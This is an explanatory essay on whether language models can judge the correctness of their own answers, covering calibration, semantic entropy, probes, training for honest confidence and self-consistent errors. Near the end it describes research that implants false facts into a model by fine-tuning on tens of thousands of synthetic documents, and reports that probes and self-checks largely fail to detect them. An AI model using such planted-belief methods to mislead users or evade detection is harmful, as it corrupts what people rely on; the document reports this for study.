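# How far AI systems can judge their own answers, and whether user complaints can catch their errors

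## What a language model has access to when it checks itself

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers to factual questions are often correct but sometimes false, and the false ones are written about as fluently as the correct ones. Self-assessment is any judgement a model makes about whether its own answer is correct. It can be a remark that the model is unsure, a stated probability, or a signal that researchers read from the model's internal activity. When self-assessment misses an error, a user may notice it and complain. How well either check can work depends on what information the model has when it answers.

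### How text becomes weights

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and after each batch adjusts the weights to make those tokens slightly more probable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as density estimation, which means matching the probability distribution of the text. Whether the text is true is not a separate part of that goal. In the second stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights using sample conversations and ratings of answers, which turns the text predictor into an assistant.

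For example, OLMo 2 32B, an openly published model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion weights. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts its training data at 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, or more than 140 tokens for every weight. The weights have no room for a copy of all that text. They also contain no index to it, because every document adjusts the same weights and nobody records which document changed which weight.

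The finished model cannot look up which training documents a claim came from, how many there were, or whether they were reliable. Claims that recur in the training data do affect the model more, but a thousand copies of one careless page can count for about as much as a thousand independent reports, unless the developer has removed the duplicates. A chatbot will usually name a source when asked, but it generates that reply from probabilities, like any other. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) asked models for references in support of false claims, and about a third of the titles GPT-4 supplied had no match in Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may well do better, but they can't look up where their claims came from either.

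When a language model answers, it has access to its weights, the conversation (the user's messages, its own earlier replies and any instructions from the company that runs the service) and the output of any tools it can call, such as a web search or a calculator. If it runs a search, it can compare its answer with an outside document, and the check is as good as that document and the model's reading of it. Otherwise, it can check the answer only against the weights that produced it.

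While it computes, a model also has access to its activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. Experiments can test whether it can report on them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activation pattern that distinguishes text in capitals from ordinary text, added patterns of this sort to the activations of several Claude models, and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, noticing and naming the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the most favourable layer and strength. Lindsey writes that failures "remain the norm". Even when a model succeeds, it is reporting its state at that moment, which gives it no access to its training history.

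The training text also has an end date, called the knowledge cutoff. According to Anthropic's product documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model was released on 1 September 2026 and its training data run to June 2026. A model's statement of its own cutoff also comes from its weights and can be wrong. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for estimating where training data end, describes models that give a cutoff that is too early while also inventing events from long after their training ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real cutoff may be a few months later than the date the developer publishes.

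### What the developer can trace

The developer is better placed because it has the training data. The two main ways to connect an answer to that data provide different information.

Influence functions address cause. They estimate how the model's output would change if the developer removed one training example and trained again. For a training example z and an answer q, the score is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

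L is the loss, a number that rises as the model finds a text less probable. ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z responds to a small change in each weight, and ∇L(q) measures the same for the answer, q. The score is high when the two are aligned, meaning that a change in the weights that makes z more probable also makes q more probable. H, the Hessian, describes how the overall training loss curves around the final weights, and the formula uses it to rescale the comparison. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens for large networks. Liu and colleagues call the computation intractable for trillions of tokens, so researchers use approximations and samples.

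In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well the approximations recover the text behind a fact. They trained small GPT-2-type models twice, once on everything and once without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For facts that only the first model had learned, they checked whether the ten highest-scoring sentences named both things the fact connects, such as Warsaw and Poland. At best, 35% of those sentences did. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences under one leading method named only one of the two. They also cite earlier work on larger models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which supporting documents reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

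In their deletion experiment, the Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported, and it still knew most of them after the supporting sentences were removed, losing 261. The models were tiny, and the test offered a fixed list of candidate answers, so elimination and general tendencies will have helped. Still, the result suggests that the set of documents that taught a model a fact is sometimes poorly defined, for the developer as much as for the model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also cautions that relying on a single family of methods may give an incomplete view of what influenced an output.

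OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, looks for matching text instead of trying to identify which training documents caused an answer. It searches the whole training set of an OLMo model for long, unusual stretches of the answer that occur there verbatim, and returns the documents in about 4.5 seconds. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a training document that contains those words and often see which website it came from. This is close to what one would want for judging reliability, but a person still has to do the judging. Liu and colleagues say that a match shows neither that the document caused the answer nor that it supports it. The method also misses paraphrases. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a piece of code was enough to make OLMoTrace miss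 the original in all but short snippets.

All this requires access to the model's training data, which few developers publish. Outsiders who study the best-known commercial models have to search public text collections that probably resemble the training data.

### Three sources of a wrong answer

Ravichander and colleagues compared the errors of a set of older models with their training text and found no single cause. The text sometimes lacked the fact, sometimes contained the error, and sometimes contained the right answer. A model checking itself has different information to draw on in each case, so its success depends heavily on the kind of error.

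Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a fact it had never learned, the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a model either retains the date from its training text or guesses, and one appearance in that text is often not enough for it to retain the date. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When a model guesses in this way, it spreads its probability over many dates and gives a different one each time. It can't tell which date is right, but a self-check can detect the spread, which is a sign that the model is guessing.

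An answer that was learned wrongly, or that has gone out of date, leaves no such sign. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. The model named Tom Wolf, who was governor when its training text ended in September 2022, but Josh Shapiro had since taken over. In other cases, the training text itself is misleading. When Ravichander and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write Python code, it used 29 software packages that do not exist under those names in the public index. Of those names, 21 appeared in a web collection used as a stand-in for the model's undisclosed training data. Some were private modules from individual projects, and others were packages that had since been withdrawn. A model that reproduces such text accurately tends to give the same wrong answer every time, which is called a self-consistent error,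 so checking the answer against the model's weights confirms it. Across six small open models, Elbadry and colleagues found that the usual confidence measures identified stale facts barely better than chance. A classifier trained on the models' activations did much better, but only after the researchers had labelled the stale facts using dated outside records.

In the remaining cases, the model has learned the fact but fails to produce it. A model may answer correctly that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, then fail to answer when asked which famous band first played there. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how common this is using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original article up to the missing word or name, and as known if the model also answered four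 plain questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. The models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when answering immediately, and 11–12% even when they could reason at length before answering.

Self-checks are most promising when the model has stored the right answer but fails to state it. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, so the models could recognise answers that they could not produce. Extended reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but could not state directly. The share of stored facts can't be assumed to hold for other subjects, because Calderon and colleagues tested well-documented facts and left out any that change with time. Their test therefore contains almost none of the stale answers that Elbadry and colleagues studied.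 Self-checks are also promising for slips of reasoning. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered two or three, but spelling the word out letter by letter would have shown that there is one.

These causes are easy to confuse from the outside. In 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 of them had information about the reform. When asked simply which province an old address is in, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question led them to give the new province, for some models in every case, so the failure was in retrieval. To a user who asks without a date, it looks as if the model has no information about the reform.

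The pattern of answers also doesn't reveal the cause of an error with certainty. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) sorted the errors of a small model, Mistral 7B, by asking each question many times. For some questions, the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of the attempts but occasionally gave the correct one. A consistent answer is therefore weak evidence of what the model has stored.

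### What a complaint is, and where it goes

A complaint is a user's statement that an answer is inaccurate. It may be a reply in the conversation, a press of the thumbs-down button under the answer, or a report to the company.

Users' replies vary a good deal in how much information they give the model. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, marked 101 places in a sample of real chats where users reacted to the previous answer. In 37 the user repeated or rephrased the request, and in 24 the user asked for clarification. In 18 the user pointed out a mistake and supplied some correction, in 13 the user pointed out a mistake without correcting it, and in 9 the user gave thanks or praise. So in 31 of the 101, users told the model outright that it had gone wrong, though some of them objected that it had misread the request rather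 than got a fact wrong. A rephrased question is implicit feedback, since it hints at dissatisfaction but leaves the reason to be inferred.

When a user types "that's wrong, it's Shapiro", the sentence becomes part of the conversation, and the model computes its next reply from the longer text with the same weights as before. The new name and the user's displeasure both shift the probabilities of possible replies, whether or not the user is right. If someone else asks about Pennsylvania a minute later, the model's input doesn't include that exchange. Some products save notes on a user and add them to later chats, but this changes only the text the model receives, not its weights. A thumbs-down or a report ordinarily goes to the developer's records and doesn't enter the conversation.

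A complaint changes a model's weights only if the developer trains on it. Most providers leave a model's weights unchanged after release, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes, partly because training on new material can damage what the model already does well. A complaint can therefore usually affect only a later model, if the developer uses it at all. Anthropic states that the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports, but it is unclear from this statement how much was included or what it changed.

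When a user complains, the model sees only that complaint in that conversation and has no record of its own training to check it against. The developer can compare thousands of complaints with each other and with the training data. This raises the questions of which of its errors a model can detect alone and what users add.

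## The case that a model can judge its own answers

Researchers who think a model can judge its own answers accept that it can't look up where its claims came from. They argue that its self-assessment can still be useful if it rests on a signal that tends to differ between right and wrong answers. There are good reasons to expect such a signal. A model that is guessing spreads its probability over many answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. A finished answer is also often easier to check than to produce, as with the facts that models could recognise but not recall. Researchers still have to find the signal and measure how strong it is.

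### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two methods that much of the later work builds on. The Anthropic team tested models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion weights, mostly straight from pretraining. They began with multiple-choice questions, where a model's confidence in an option is the probability it gives to that option's letter as the next token. In the largest models, these probabilities roughly matched how often the options were right, so options given 70% were right about 70% of the time.

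P(True) extends this to open questions. The model answers a question, and the researchers then put the question and the answer into a new prompt that asks whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to A. The method worked poorly without examples in the prompt, and P(True) was usually near 50%. It worked better when the prompt contained 20 example judgements with the correct verdicts. Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for computer programs and long calculations.

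The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school maths problems and short Python programs. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and the gap widened as the models grew. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. If so, larger models should be better at judging their own answers, even though their mistakes are subtler.

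P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is an estimate of whether the model will answer a question correctly, made before it answers. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels from the question alone.

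The 52-billion-weight model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It gave 78% when the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although its P(IK) training had used only questions without accompanying text. So the estimate depends on more than how obscure the question sounds. A comparison with outside observers is needed to settle whether it reflects the model's own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question.

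### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

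ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

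Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, which looks good. The AUROC compares each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 40 × 20 = 800 pairs, the two tie in 40 × 10 + 30 × 20 = 1,000, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the other 300. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62, which isn't far above the 0.5 expected by chance. A user who kept only the 90% answers would discard 30 right answers to remove 20 wrong ones, and a fifth of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

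A model that assigned 70% confidence to all 100 answers and got 70 of them right would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. So good calibration alone doesn't show that a model can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

ECE also changes with the choice of bins, so many researchers prefer the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. In the example, it is 0.205, barely better than the 0.21 from giving every answer 70% confidence.

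On new trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86 in the largest model. Kadavath and colleagues then applied the version trained only on trivia to other tasks, where the signal carried over but was usually weaker. It scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on Python programs, 0.62 on school maths problems and 0.61 on story completion, and its confidence was often badly calibrated. Training on everything except the school maths problems raised the school maths score to 0.75.

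### Four ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This adds only a few tokens and works with any model, including commercial ones whose developers don't release token probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for a likelihood for every option of a multiple-choice question, which also shows how a model divides its confidence among the options it rejects. However, a model generates its stated confidence like any other text, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

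P(True) reads a probability directly instead of using a number the model writes. It requires access to token probabilities and one more pass through the model, which takes little compute because the model produces only one token. Good calibration also requires example judgements with known verdicts, which should come from the same kind of task.

Agreement among repeated samples needs no examples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer each question ten times with some randomness. A second language model then compared the answers and put two in the same cluster if each implied the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. From the clusters they computed the entropy, a measure of spread:

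SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of samples in cluster c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If eight share one meaning and two share another, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. The method can run on text alone, but it takes about ten times as much computation per answer, plus the computation for the comparisons. The clustering also makes mistakes. When Llama 2 sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method counted the difference as uncertainty. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the method also can't detect errors that the model makes consistently, because the samples then agree.

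A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. The researchers run the model on questions whose answers they have marked right or wrong, and record the activations at one point, say at the last token, as a list of numbers h. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

p(right) = σ(w·h + b)

matches the marks as closely as possible, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once fitted, the probe costs almost nothing to run, since the model computes h anyway. But fitting one takes marked answers and access to the activations, which outsiders have only for models with published weights.

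Farquhar and colleagues compared three of these methods on six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights and five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did even worse when trained and tested on different sets of questions. The result supports the optimists because the samples contained information about the models' errors that asking "true or false?" failed to bring out. These are old models, and P(True) improved with model size in the same tests, so the gap may be smaller today.

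### Recent results on single questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a stated confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some were calculations or puzzles about moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that no model could have, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among four options and saying 25% each time gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

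The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the models scored well partly because they were often right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of questions correctly, and stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a score of about 0.143. Its actual score was lower, which is better, so its confidence carried some information about individual questions. It is harder to say how much, because a model can do well on this test by being sure about the sums and unsure about the kiosks.

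Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was one of the newest Google models tested. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but scored 0.121 at high effort.

Self-assessment doesn't seem to require a large model. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared five models, from Ministral 3B, with 3 billion weights, up to GPT-4.1. On questions from medical entrance exams, GPT-4.1 was right about 45% of the time and Ministral about 20%. Yet the best AUROC from any method was 0.74 for Ministral and 0.67 for GPT-4.1. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 did better, with 0.71 to Ministral's 0.62.

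These figures somewhat overstate how well both models did, because each is the best result from nine scoring methods, chosen using the same questions as the test. A weak model may also make cruder mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from smaller models than when they came from larger ones.

The nine methods gave quite different results, which supports the view that poor self-assessment often comes from poor elicitation. One method gave Ministral up to four of its own answers as lettered options and used the probability of the letter it chose as its confidence. On the medical questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.55. Kapikiran and colleagues then added the option "none of the above", which the model couldn't select, and treated a low probability for that option as a sign of confidence. With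 the same model and questions, the AUROC rose to 0.68. The extra option helped in 11 of 12 such comparisons.

### Predicting success on whole tasks

It would be useful for a model working as an agent, taking many steps with tools, to predict before starting a task whether it will fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could do than to the ones they couldn't. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

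Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' estimates improve during a task. They gave ten models 499 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified and asked for a new estimate after every use of a tool. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, partly because their confidence kept rising on tasks they would eventually fail. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

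Stronger systems are still overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Removing problems that were badly stated or already solved left 87. The model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled 9. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored.

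The AUROC, however, was 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75% (24%), and 5 of the other 70 (7%). This is the reverse of the worked example, since the calibration was very poor but the ranking was useful. A mathematician with time for only a few of these problems would have done well to start with those the model rated highest.

Both numbers call for some caution. The model chose problems on which it rated its chances as good, so the list was bound to contain a disproportionate share of its overestimates. Nine successes are also few for estimating an AUROC, and some of those solutions used the same proof idea. But the gap between an average confidence of 62% and a success rate of 10% is probably too large for selection alone to explain.

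### Correcting overconfidence

Optimists first reply that overconfidence is the easy part to fix. If a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, its operator can measure this on a few hundred marked answers and then treat 90% as 70%. Kadavath and colleagues did something similar with models that post-training based on human ratings had made far too confident. They raised the temperature, a setting that divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a constant and so brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 2.5, a 95% chance for one of two options becomes 76%. The same setting largely corrected the calibration on three different sets of questions.

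This kind of correction changes the confidence scores but not their order, so it can bring the ECE close to zero without changing the AUROC. It can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives both the same confidence. The optimists' case therefore depends more on the ranking results, where recent models are usually better than chance but well short of reliable.

Some models also adjust when they see their own failures. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, with tasks chosen so that the model could do half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Even Sonnet's estimates of its chances of success stayed too high, and it earned more mainly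 because it turned down more contracts, not because it got better at telling which ones it could complete.

Training goes further, because it can change the ranking too. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes a confident guess free. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) has the model state a confidence q with its answer and subtracts the Brier score from the reward:

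reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

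The choice of the Brier score matters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honesty, but it has no upper limit. Under that penalty, a model whose best answer had a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average by giving it and stating 30% confidence. It could earn 0 by writing deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.09 on average and nonsense still earns 0, so the model gains nothing by writing nonsense. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and also uses the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

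Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small open models to say whether they know an answer. They put each trivia question to the model and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. To measure the result they used d′, which compares how often the model claims to know the questions it gets right with how often it claims to know the ones it gets wrong:

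d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the claims carry no information. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, if confidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers.

High accuracy can be mistaken for self-knowledge, which is the reason for using d′. Gemini 3 Flash got 92.7% of the questions right, and its claims matched its results 90.7% of the time. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed to know the answer would have scored 92.7%. The published rates imply that Gemini claimed to know the answers to about 88% of the questions it got wrong, compared with about 77% for GPT-5.2 and 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their d′ values were 0.68, 0.94 and 0.95, respectively.

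Park and colleagues trained a model by making many copies with slightly altered weights, scoring each copy, and moving the weights towards the copies that did best. A copy earned 2 points for a right answer with "yes", none for a wrong answer with "yes", and 1 for any answer with "no". This raised d′ in Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02. By the published rates, the model said yes to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before training, and to 71% and 31% afterwards. The gain carried over to other question sets and to languages other than English.

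The benefit of training self-assessment also carried over to invented facts. Park and colleagues first taught a model some fictional facts, then trained it to assess its own answers using only ordinary trivia. The model became better at identifying which of the fictional facts it had learned. Because those facts appeared nowhere in its pretraining, this is good evidence that such training does more than teach a model which topics sound familiar.

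In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or delegate it to a stronger system. They measured the decisions by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both decisions equally, so that always choosing "solve" doesn't earn a high score. On maths problems, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each correct decision, raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.51 to 0.80 and left its ability to solve the problems intact. Supervised training on the bare labels lowered the score to 0.41, and the model kept only 13% of its problem-solving ability.

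The trained model did slightly better than semantic entropy (0.75) and a simpler measure of agreement (0.78), both of which needed five full solutions per problem. It made its decision in about 151 tokens, without solving the problem. Over three training runs it averaged 0.85, against 0.71 for a probe. The results were weaker for science questions, where Qwen3-4B rose from 0.42 to 0.64. Yang and colleagues also used a generous definition for the maths scores, counting a problem as solvable if the model got it right even once in five attempts. A decision to solve could therefore be scored as correct even if the model got the problem wrong in four of the five attempts.

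Each of these training methods requires an answer key, because the reward depends on whether the model's answer matches a stored one. The key for a maths problem is nearly always right and stays right, but the key for a factual question is only as accurate and up to date as its source. The model learns to predict whether its answer will match that key.

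## The case that self-checking misses what training got wrong

An answer key can teach a model to judge its own answers because the key adds information from outside the model. Sceptics of self-assessment doubt how far a model can get without that help. They accept that a model's confidence often falls when it is guessing, but argue that nothing comparable happens when its training taught it something false. Their argument has three steps:

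1. Without tools, a model computes its self-check from the same weights as its answer, so a falsehood in the weights affects both.
2. A model that has consistently learned a falsehood states it as confidently, and repeats it as reliably, as it would a truth.
3. Self-checks are therefore weakest on the errors that a model learned in training.

The first step is true of any model working without tools, but it proves less than it seems to. The weights hold much more than the false claim, including information that may conflict with it. A model that has learned a wrong boiling point for water has also learned about cooking and steam engines, and a self-check could draw on that. Experiments are needed to test whether it does, and to test the second step.

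The argument is strongest when the training text was wrong or has gone out of date. It is weaker when the text lacked the fact, because repeated sampling can expose a guess. It is also weaker when the model learned something correctly but fails to state it.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more with some randomness. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

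They did this for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion weights, using trivia and science questions. Errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of all errors. The largest of these models are small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in the strongest systems.

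Tan and colleagues then tested how well the usual methods separate right answers from each kind of error. The table shows the AUROC averaged over both sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained and tested on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
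| Probe, trained on one set and tested on the other | 0.89 | 0.75 |

As Farquhar and colleagues warned, semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time it is asked, because it measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so these errors score as slightly safer than right answers, and the AUROC falls below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

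The other methods test the second step more fairly, and it only partly holds. P(True) and the probes do worse on self-consistent errors but stay above chance, so the model does process these falsehoods somewhat differently from truths. However, using this difference takes outside help. The best results came from probes that researchers had trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and these probes lost accuracy when trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse.

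These experiments don't establish that the models learned the errors from their training text. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the text or biases from later training may be responsible, but they don't determine the cause. A cleaner test needs errors whose origin is known.

### False facts implanted by training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, created such errors deliberately. They made up 24 false facts, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each one, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result, usually with one false fact at a time. For comparison, they tried to get the original model to treat the false facts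 as true through instructions alone.

In one test, the researchers told the models, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the rate of false answers only slightly in the trained models, but substantially in the models that had just received the false fact as an instruction. In another test, the trained models had to find the mistake in a passage that stated the false fact. They usually missed it unless the fact was very implausible.

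More reasoning didn't help either. With six of the facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, the researchers asked for up to 30 reasoning steps or forced a fixed amount of reasoning. The effect was negligible, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model began repeating itself, so a newer model that can reason usefully for much longer might do better. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training for reasoning may not have rewarded models for questioning what they have learned.

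The exceptions were falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to say that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This supports the qualification to the first step, that a self-check can catch a learned falsehood if it clashes with enough of the model's other knowledge. A self-check is less likely to catch a wrong baking temperature or an invented detail of a golfer's career, because these clash with much less of that knowledge.

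Warnings in the training text had little effect. The researchers began every document with a notice that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false claims. Both notices weakened belief in the most implausible claims but made little or no difference to the others, even though the models could recognise the documents as false when asked about them directly. It also made no difference whether the documents attributed the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none. Training can therefore make a model believe a claim without preserving the evidence that the claim was unreliable. One precaution that worked was to train on chats containing an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. The model then stopped asserting the claim once the instruction was gone.

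Some models could name the subject of their recent training, but they did so about equally often whether they were asked what false information or what true information they had just learned. The subject had become prominent in the model, but this did not show whether the claim was true, so naming the subject was not evidence of successful self-checking.

The results were similar when the researchers examined the model's activations. Probes they had trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, and the facts those falsehoods replaced as false. They also trained a stricter probe to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths in a smaller Llama model. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed all the invented events from after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it.

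These experiments are the strongest evidence for the third step, because the researchers knew which claims were false and how the model had learned them. They show that a self-check can fail almost completely on a learned falsehood, but not how often this happens with ordinary errors. Thousands of documents consistently stated each false fact, whereas ordinary web text often contains both a mistake and its correction. The closest natural case is the outdated facts that Elbadry and colleagues studied, on which the usual confidence measures were barely better than chance.

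### Confidence in an answer as one's own

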